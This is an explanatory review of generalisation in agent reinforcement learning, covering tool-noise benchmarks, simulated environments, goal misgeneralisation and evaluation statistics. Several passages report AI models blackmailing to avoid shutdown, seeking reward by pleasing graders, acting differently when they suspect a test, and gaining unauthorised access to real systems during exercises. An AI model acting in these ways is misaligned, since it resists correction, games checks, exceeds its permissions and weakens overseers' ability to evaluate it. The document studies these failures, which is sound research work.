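*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) observes that most reinforcement learning for language-model agents takes place in idealised settings. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how agents perform outside such settings in *AgentRobustBench*. They tested 21 models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on 199 tasks that each require a correct tool call. They disturbed the tasks in 22 ways, each based on a reported software fault or a published study.

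Typing errors and rewording lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Adding a second tool with the same or a similar function usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Misleading descriptions of a tool's price or speed lowered it by about 40 points on average, and an error message in reply to the first call lowered it by about 30. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points to error messages, and Qwen3-8B lost 29.

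The researchers then applied domain randomisation to a 3-billion-parameter model, replacing all of its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones. They left out error messages because these appear only when a tool runs, and the examples were fixed text. The table compares the accuracies and losses the researchers report for models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and training examples | Clean tasks, before | Clean tasks, after | After an error message, before | After an error message, after |
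|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, clean | 57% | 70% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, clean | 52% | 63% | 34% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, clean | 61% | 64% | 37% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, disturbed | 61% | 64% | 37% | 41% |

Training on clean examples made all three models better at clean tasks and slightly worse at recovering from errors. Training on disturbed examples improved both skills, even though the model had never practised with an error message. It scored 46% across all the disturbances, compared with 40% for the same model trained on clean examples.

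The reason seems to be that the model gave up less often than the one trained on clean examples. After an error message, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 times, and in 380 of those cases it made no second call. The other model failed 702 times, and in about 240 of those cases it made no second call. It also made about 34 more wrong calls, so part of the change is that it kept trying without better judgement.

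The gains were larger for kinds of disturbance that the model had practised. On tasks with misleading tool descriptions, accuracy was 19% after training without disturbances. It rose to 23% when training included only the other kinds of disturbance, and to 30% when it included misleading descriptions too. This resembles the finding on state coverage that extra variety helps most on cases similar to those it includes.

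It is less clear how much the improvement would help in real use. The error always came on the first call, and the benchmark gave full credit for retrying with the correct tool, whatever the error was. A real system that rejects an agent's password will reject it again, and a payment that timed out may have gone through, in which case a retry pays twice. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, so the results provide little evidence about long tasks in which errors accumulate.

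*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports the opposite experiment. During training, a program made between 0% and 10% of tool calls fail at random, and the final test had no failures. A 3-billion-parameter model's performance held up at mild failure rates but was noticeably worse at high ones. The experiment measures how much noise in training hurts performance, but it could not show any benefit because the test had no failures for the agent to recover from. Neither experiment both trained and tested agents with error messages.

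### What happens to other skills

An agent may also have to do kinds of work it was not trained on. Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one text environment at a time and tested it on the others. The environments included WebShop, where the agent searches an online shop for a product, ALFWorld, which involves household chores, and Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle.

They also tested a simple form of variation. In half the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a remark that the wall is blue or a description of a monitor showing a random shop page. The task, available actions and reward stayed the same. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

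| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4% | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4% | 15.0% | 24.8% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5% | 12.8% | 11.0% |

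Training in each environment raised the agent's score on that environment's tasks by 24 to 47 points, but often lowered its scores on the other tasks. Irrelevant text reduced these losses in the first four rows without hurting progress in the training environment. It did not eliminate them, and Sokoban scores were slightly lower with it. The WebShop losses may look worse than they would for an established skill, because the model had learned WebShop in a short warm-up just before the experiment.

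Training environments that resembled the test environment did not preserve skills better. In a second set of runs, Liu, Guan and colleagues started from a model that had also studied demonstrations from SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where the agent handles objects much as it does in ALFWorld. The model's success rate on SciWorld fell from 18% to 10% after training on ALFWorld, and from 18% to 13% after training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle. The researchers suggest that environments preserve other skills better when they give the agent more to read and require longer plans. They call this evidence indicative because it comes from only four environments.

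The study shows that a model can forget during narrow training, and that some clutter in its observations reduces the forgetting. It doesn't compare deterministic with random responses, because the added text never changed what an action did. It also doesn't show how much a model forgets when it trains on many environments at once.

### Letting a language model play the environment

Building many sandboxes is expensive, so some developers have a language model stand in for part of the environment. In *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one model writes tasks for an agent and is rewarded most when the agent solves about half of them. Under some assumptions, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. On a benchmark of tool calls, agents trained this way did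 better than agents trained on random or fixed sets of generated tasks.

A language model can also simulate the tools an agent uses. The agent sends a command or a search query, and the simulator writes what the real system might have returned. The Qwen team trained *Qwen-AgentWorld* to do this on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of software. A developer can tell the simulator in ordinary language to return an error, split a result over several pages or leave out part of an answer.

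To train search agents, the team had the simulator create fictional worlds, such as the smartphone market of 2029, each based on a database of 300 to 500 made-up records. The agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory, and it is less likely to mistake invented facts for real ones. The team also instructed the simulator not to give full answers in its search results, so that the agent had to open pages.

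They then compared simulated training with training on a live search engine, starting from the same 35-billion-parameter model. They tested the agents on WideSearch, in which an agent fills in tables with facts from the real web. The score combines how many of the required entries the agent found with how many of its entries were correct. In the first 60 training steps, the score rose from 34.0% to 50.3% with simulated training and to 45.6% with the live search engine.

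Much of the difference comes from how many pages the agents opened. The agent in the simulator went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the agent on the live engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information to manage without opening more pages. The comparison therefore combines two changes, since the simulated engine was also harder. Training on a live engine with shortened results might have produced the same habit of opening more pages, but the team did not report testing this.

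Training in simulation did little good without instructions to control the simulator. On Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step tasks across 32 applications, the starting model scored 32.4%. It scored 31.5% after training in an uncontrolled simulator and 36.1% after training in a controlled one, which was given a summary of the environment's hidden contents and directions for each turn, including which errors to inject. All these tests used real tools, so the gains are not just skill at exploiting the simulator. However, the simulator's own developers reported these results, and the comparison with a live engine covers only one model and one kind of task.

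### When the simulated world is wrong

A language model that simulates a tool can wrongly predict what the tool's code would do. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 400 tool calls from 167 simulated services. Each model received the complete state of the service, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The researchers then compared these predictions with the results of running the code.

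The models got the resulting data exactly right in 32.5% to 42.3% of cases. Almost all the errors came from calls that should have changed something, and the models got only 10% to 23% of those calls right. When a call should have changed five items, no model was right more than 4% of the time. Letting the models reason at length first made little difference.

In one case, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings and the real code accepted them all. Four models rejected them. Three treated ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid, and one treated the sightings as duplicates although they were more than 11 days apart. In another case, a model replied that a task was already complete when the data it had just received showed the task was in progress.

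Requiring an exact match makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. In 23% to 28% of the failures that involved three or more changes, the correct data included values that nobody could predict from the code, such as the time of execution. Most of the failures had other causes.

The agent often can't see such errors. For four of the seven models, the simulator's reply was exactly right in between half and two-thirds of the failures with three or more changes. An agent might book a room, read that the booking succeeded, and later fail the task because the simulator never recorded it. Training would then discourage a correct action. If the simulator makes the same mistake in every attempt, more attempts will not average it out, just as more episodes do not correct a wrong friction value in a robot simulator.

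Liu, Hui and colleagues did not train any agents, so they don't show how much harm these errors do. They also gave each model the correct state before every call. A simulator that has to remember the state over a long task could do worse, because its early mistakes would carry over.

*EnvSimBench* did not include *Qwen-AgentWorld*, but it did include Qwen3.5-397B, from which the Qwen team built its larger simulator. That model had the highest overall score, 42.3%, but got only 23% of the data-changing calls right. The success with search agents may therefore not extend to every kind of tool. A search doesn't change any data, and in a fictional world its results only need to be consistent with each other. Booking systems and databases depend on the updates that the models got wrong. For such tools, a developer can run real code in a sandbox and use the language model only to write varied tasks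 and choose which faults to inject.

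## Does varied training settle what an agent aims at, as well as what it can do?

An agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It can happen when two goals always earn the same reward in training, just as a learner can't tell apart two features that always vary together.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents competently pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar environments. They distinguish this from the more familiar failure, in which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does nothing sensible. An agent that fails in that way may cause an accident, but they argue that one competently pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because its skill can lead to much worse outcomes.

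### The coin at the end of the level

Their main experiment used the platform game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level. The agent trained on generated levels and learned to get past their enemies and obstacles.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to reach the end.

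This would not have been clear from the score alone, because an agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that could only hit the coin in passing. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come only from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it kept running to the right after passing the coin.

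"Reach the end" is a guess about what the agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far.

The algorithm, PPO, also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these estimates. One training run had therefore produced two wrong goals, "go right" in the network that acts and "be at the wall" in the network that evaluates. Anyone who inspected only the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

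### Which variation separates the goals

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, another goal must match the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Second, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, because an agent that had memorised a handful of levels would get stuck in a new one before it could pursue any goal. Varying the layout of levels therefore makes an agent more competent, but it also lets the agent pursue a wrong goal in new levels.

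One way to test whether a policy is pursuing a goal is to compare how probable its path would be if an agent were heading for some square with how probable it would be under a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the goal square was moved and the policy walked to its old position. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that this policy was goal-directed. It gave 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

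In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made agents go for it far more reliably, and a larger share helped more. By the 2023 figures, an agent that always runs to the end would miss a moved coin about 45% of the time, so with 2% of levels changed it would lose less than 1% of the available reward. It is surprising that such a small loss was enough to change the agents' behaviour. The likely reason is that the learning algorithm doesn't respond only to the average reward. Within a changed level, going for the coin earns 10 points, while running to the end may earn nothing.

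Adding noise would probably not have had this effect. Sticky actions would have made the player jump late, and random starts would have put it in other parts of the level, but the coin would still have been at the end. Training needs some cases that reward the intended goal and not its rival, and only moving the coin away from the end produces such cases.

It is hard to predict how much training must vary before an agent learns the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner helped, but the mouse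 kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Sometimes the designer hasn't settled what the agent should aim at either. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if the designer wanted it to seek yellow objects. The training data fit both goals.

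The rival goal can also be a useful step towards the intended one. In another maze game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped it earn reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather keys it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed which keys it already held.

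As with any linked features, a designer has to notice the rival goal before adding levels that separate it from the intended one.

### Teaching a model the reasons

For a language model, the intended goal is something like "help people, honestly and within the rules", but an enormous number of other goals fit the same training data. In one well-known case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

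Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. They think the cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas the dilemmas put the model in control of software tools. Where the training gave no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from general text, including science fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

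They first tried generating thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and training the model on responses without misbehaviour. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 then misbehaved in the tests. Amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
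| Dilemmas like the tests, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the last row, the dilemma is faced by a person instead of the model. The person asks for advice about a situation where breaking a rule would achieve something reasonable, and the model answers thoughtfully. These conversations were much less like the tests than the other data, yet they worked as well with about a twenty-eighth of the amount.

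The models differed more in separate automated audits, where training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on the test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in situations unlike those cases far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on a test can therefore do harm in one respect, because the test no longer detects a problem that is still there.

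The quality of the answers mattered as much as whether the data was distant or close. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues got similar results with material that showed no dilemmas of this kind. Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories of AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools the model never needed, along with longer and more varied instructions, to chat-based safety exercises, and behaviour in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster. This is close to domain randomisation, since the task stayed the same while its surroundings varied.

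One way to understand these results is to compare them with the coin example. "Don't take the bait in this type of story" and "act ethically" produce the same good actions in all the test-like cases. An answer that explains why blackmail is wrong fits the second goal much better than the first, so it separates the two even when both lead to the same actions. Kutasov and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, that the principles teach more than the actions do, but say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also tested mainly small and mid-sized models, and don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

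Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reached a compatible result with a different method. They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, science, education and other subjects. OpenAI reports evidence that the improvement extended beyond the training situations.

### When variety favours the grader

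Varied training seems beneficial, but there is an argument that it can also produce a goal nobody wants. In reinforcement learning, a model gets its reward from a checking program, or grader. Instead of learning each task, the model could learn to work out what the grader will reward and supply that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

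Suppose a habit that earns reward in only one environment, such as a trick for one kind of puzzle, appears in 1% of the model's first attempts there. Reasoning about the grader appears in 0.01% of attempts, but it appears and works in every environment. The developer can run a million attempts and divides them equally among the environments.

| Environments | Rewarded uses of each local trick | Rewarded uses of reasoning about the grader |
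|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Each rewarded use makes the habit behind it more likely. With one environment, the model learns the trick long before the general strategy gets going. With 1,000 environments, each trick gets a tenth as much reinforcement as the general strategy, because what the model learns about graders in one environment helps in all the others. (The counts use the starting rates. In training both habits would become more common, and an early lead would tend to grow.)

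In this example, if the general strategy is ten times rarer at the start, it needs ten times as many environments to catch up. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, finds a similar relationship in a toy model of the same question. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

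A trait does not even need to cause the reward in order to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which links the change in a trait's average to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproduction. For a trait that appears in a share z of attempts, the covariance is

z(1 − z) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

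If 10% of attempts have the trait and succeed 60% of the time, against 50% for the others, the covariance between the trait and success is 0.009. If no attempts have the trait, the covariance is zero, however useful the trait would be. The paper reports training a small simulated policy with GRPO, which compares several attempts at one task, using rewards that depended only on the quality of an action. Traits that went along with quality became more common, traits that went against it became rarer, and a trait that no action displayed stayed at zero. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that a developer can influence the outcome before any reward arrives, through the motives that the model tries out.

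Pleasing the grader helps in every environment, but so do checking one's work carefully and sincerely trying to do what the user asked. Variety favours all of these over local tricks, so it gives no reason by itself to expect that the model will care about the grader. Whether the model learns to do the task or to please the grader depends on cases where the two differ, such as a faulty test that passes broken code. In CoinRun, the reward moved with the coin, so the cases that separated the intended goal from its rival taught the intended one. When a grader is wrong, however, the reward still follows its verdict, which teaches the model to please the grader. Adding more environments makes this worse if some of them have faulty graders, and fixing the graders matters more than the number of environments.

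The evidence so far concerns reinforcement learning in general more than varied training in particular. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The researchers used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another, then checked whose wishes it followed. Later versions acted more in line with what the grader wanted.

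vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. It is a single small replication on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Neither study trained models on more and less varied collections of environments with the same computing budget, which is what a test of the prediction about variety would need.

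Reward-seeking might also be limited to situations where the model expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, ones that were faulty or impossible and so rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. When a request involved no hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it could be made to do such things if the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was visible in its environment.

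That differs from earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, described in the same article, in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in general. Nobody has a good account of when a habit stays in the context where it was learned and when it spreads. But the Anthropic case shows that one model can have two sets of behaviour and switch between them depending on whether a situation looks like a test.

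### Mistaking the world for a test

A robot trained with domain randomisation doesn't need to distinguish the simulator from the physical world. The distinction matters for a language model, because an action that is harmless in an exercise can do real damage outside one, and a model that can tell the two apart may act differently in each.

The usual worry is that a model behaves well when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, an evaluation will find misbehaviour 2% of the time, a tenth of the rate in real use. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and that this type of reasoning increased during training aimed at capabilities. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the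 UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on audits before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and test awareness weakens the audits.

In 2026 the opposite mistake did damage. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the exercises had no internet connection, but a configuration error had provided one. Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures.

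It later withdrew this explanation, because the models had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real and had tended to disregard or misread it. In the most serious case, researchers restarted the model partway through and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the same model, shown individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. So the model was able to recognise that a system was real, but its drive to complete the task seems to have overridden that ability.

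Another model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic reran the incident from the same point, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Biased reasoning of this kind appeared in training transcripts but did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding more alignment environments reduced it on a test that the model had not trained on, so the right kind of variety seems to have helped here too. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the model involved. Whenever they did take such actions, they had first stated, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. A simulation can't show what a model would do if it knew that the harm was real, so Anthropic is cautious about the result.

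These incidents also count against a proposal to deliberately keep a powerful system so unsure whether it is still in training that it always behaves well, in case it is penalised for misbehaving. Critics reply that a sufficiently capable system would find out, since the real world is much larger and more detailed than any simulation. A more immediate problem is that uncertainty makes a system cautious only if training punished recklessness in the situations it thinks it might be in. In these exercises, breaking in was the task, and treating the real world as an exercise made the models less careful.

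### For and against broader alignment training

If models go wrong in situations missing from their training, one response is to train them on more of those situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, makes this case using a network that learns to recognise forks. If it is trained on forks with three and five tines, it will probably recognise one with four but may well fail on one with two. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is even further from its training data. The post argues that most alignment tests are like a slightly unfamiliar fork seen from a familiar angle, whereas going from a chatbot to a system with real power is more like the fork seen through the table.

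The post proposes broadening training in two ways. The first is to add kinds of decision that rarely come up in ordinary use, such as whether to help a user who argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control, or whether to steer people towards a world that most of them would prefer. The second is to vary the setting, length and details around each decision, so that the model learns which features don't matter. A small proportion of such cases might be enough, which would keep the cost low. The CoinRun result with 2% of levels is encouraging, though learning to find a moved coin is far simpler than learning when to defer to people.

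The post's own main objection concerns training a model to reach conclusions about its goals. A developer might train a system to seek power ruthlessly and reason very well, then finish with lessons in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. Those lessons would in effect be a lie about what the rest of the training produced. A strong reasoner might notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. If the rest of the training didn't conflict with the lessons, they could instead settle a question about its goals that would otherwise stay open.

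This worry concerns capability as much as coverage, since a weak reasoner would not go back over its conclusions, so tests on today's models could make the method look better than it is. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* is perhaps the nearest thing to a trial of the proposal. It worked well, but the model had no strong training towards an opposing goal. An experiment that combined the advice data with such training, in models of increasing reasoning ability, would test the objection directly.

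## How can one measure how far learned behaviour extends?

An agent can earn a high score by memorising, by reacting well in a narrow range of situations, or by learning something that works more widely. A developer can't distinguish these from a single average score, but can do so by running four tests in order and reporting each result separately.

### Four tests

1. Score a policy that ignores its observations, such as a replayed list of actions or an agent that sees only the clock. If it does nearly as well as the trained agent, the task doesn't require reacting, and the trained agent's score is no evidence that it can react. The developer needs a different task before going further.
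2. Add noise to the training cases, for example with sticky actions, random starts or small pushes. Compare the result with that of an agent trained under the same noise, because noise makes some tasks harder for everyone. If the first agent does much worse, it has probably learned one path or a narrow band around it.
3. Test on new cases from the generator that made the training cases. A drop usually means that the agent trained on too few cases, or that it can't perceive how they differ.
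4. Test on cases outside the training distribution, changing one named thing at a time, such as friction, the shape of the objects or the length of the task. Trying several distances shows roughly where the behaviour breaks down along that dimension. The result gives no information about dimensions that nobody thought to vary.

The order of the tests matters because an early failure can explain later ones. If a robot falls over whenever someone nudges it, its falls on a slippery floor are weak evidence of a problem with friction. Passing an early test doesn't predict the later results. The maze agents, for example, coped with sticky actions but failed on new mazes.

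Developers often train many policies and keep the one that does best on the test cases. Its score on those cases then overstates how well it will do on others, for the same reason that the best score in a faulty simulator overstates how well a robot will do in reality. Developers need one set of new cases for choosing a policy and another for scoring it.

Tests outside the training distribution can separate methods that perform similarly within it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares three ways of training a robot to pick up and place objects, all with similar success under familiar conditions. It then tests them on new kinds of objects and, separately, from starting poses outside the training range. The policy trained only on real demonstrations did much worse in both tests. Adding simulated demonstrations helped, and adding reinforcement learning in simulation gave the smallest drops. *One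 Phase Is Enough* (2026) compares two methods with equal computing budgets under four kinds of shift, and reports that the better method's relative advantage grew to 61% outside the training distribution. A pooled figure like this helps compare methods, but someone who plans to use the robot needs the result for each shift.

The robot benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) includes both changes made before a run and changes made during it, which test different things. If the cup moves before the arm starts, a policy can succeed by looking once and choosing a stored movement, but if the cup moves while the arm is reaching for it, the policy has to keep looking.

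Measuring how far behaviour extends also requires choosing test cases that represent the real world. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses 120 objects for this, because no large enough dataset of objects exists. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy may score well in simulation only by exploiting the simulator's errors. Testing the policy in a second simulator or in a few trials on the real machine can reveal this.

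### How many observations a test contains

If the environment is deterministic, the start is fixed, and the policy doesn't choose actions at random, every run is the same, so 1,000 runs give no more evidence than one. If the policy does choose actions at random, the runs differ, but they still test only one start in one level. Measuring how far the behaviour extends requires different starts, levels or random events.

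If episodes are independent and an agent fails in each with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 episodes, this chance is 4.9% when p is 1%, and lower when p is higher. A developer who sees no failures in 300 episodes can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is about 3/n for n failure-free episodes, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. A single failure in 300 episodes raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

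Episodes on the same level are not independent, because an agent that fails a level once is likely to fail it again. If each level has m episodes and the correlation between outcomes on the same level is r, then n episodes in total are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. The correlation is 0 if the level makes no difference to the outcome, and 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on any given level. The table uses r = 0.5.

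| Levels | Episodes per level | Total episodes | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

More episodes on the same ten levels would never give more information than 20 independent ones. A developer who can run 1,000 episodes learns most by running each on a different level.

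The same problem arises when language-model agents attempt each task several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the average success rate over M tasks with N attempts each as

(B + W/N) / M.

B is the variance of the success probability between tasks, W is the average variance between attempts at one task, and N is the number of attempts per task. More attempts per task reduce only the W/N part of the uncertainty in the average success rate, while more tasks also reduce the part due to B. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points.

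The right formula depends on what the developer wants to know. If the question is only how an agent does on these 20 tasks, more attempts can make the answer as precise as needed. If the 20 tasks are a sample of the work the agent will do, more attempts can't remove the uncertainty about the other tasks, or correct for a sample that doesn't resemble that work.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that solves a task with probability 0.9 solves it eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Researchers write pass^k for the probability that all k attempts succeed and pass@k for the probability that at least one does. The average success rate, pass@1, doesn't determine either. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but pass^8 is 0.4% for the first agent and 50% for the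 second.

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 18 successes in 20 attempts, this gives 35% for pass^8. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%, but this method overestimates pass^8 on average.

The attempts must also not affect each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that these estimates hold when earlier attempts leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. If the first attempt cancels a customer's order, the second is a different task.

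In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt each of their benchmark's 507 business tasks 20 times. In each task, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools. The sandbox resets before each attempt, and a program checks the final state of the database, including for changes the agent should not have made.

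| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks in all 20 attempts and succeeded in about 36% of its attempts at the others. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them in all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but few of them reliably. On average across 14 models, about 80% of failures involved trouble with tools, such as not recovering from an error message or a failed search.

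Repeated attempts make the benchmark's averages less precise than the same number of independent attempts would. Claude Opus 5 made 10,140 attempts, and the standard error of its average is 1.9 percentage points, about what 610 independent attempts would give. GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%, too close to Claude Opus 5's average for the benchmark to rank the two models overall. On hotel and travel bookings, however, GPT-5.4 succeeded 68% of the time and Claude Opus 5 50%.

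Repeated attempts can also show what training changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on this kind of task. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, with the largest increase in banking support, from 48% to 62%. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts hardly changed. Training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones. Although the banking average rose, the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 banking tasks.

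Repeating a task can sometimes rule out bad luck as the reason an agent failed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, gives agents three attempts at each task. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of the tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, and comparing two versions of an agent task by task. Many researchers don't collect the data needed for this. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), papers often report only pass@1, and too often from a single run.

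### What a guarantee for new environments assumes

A developer can sometimes calculate a limit on failures in new environments without a separate test set. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, did this for a simulated vehicle that has to drive between 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, using a distance sensor. They chose among 50 simple steering rules as follows:

1. Before seeing any data, fix a starting distribution P₀ over the steering rules, here with equal probability for each.
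2. Draw N obstacle courses at random and record which rules collide on which courses.
3. Choose a new distribution P over the rules that makes the limit below as small as possible. For each drive, the vehicle draws a rule from P.

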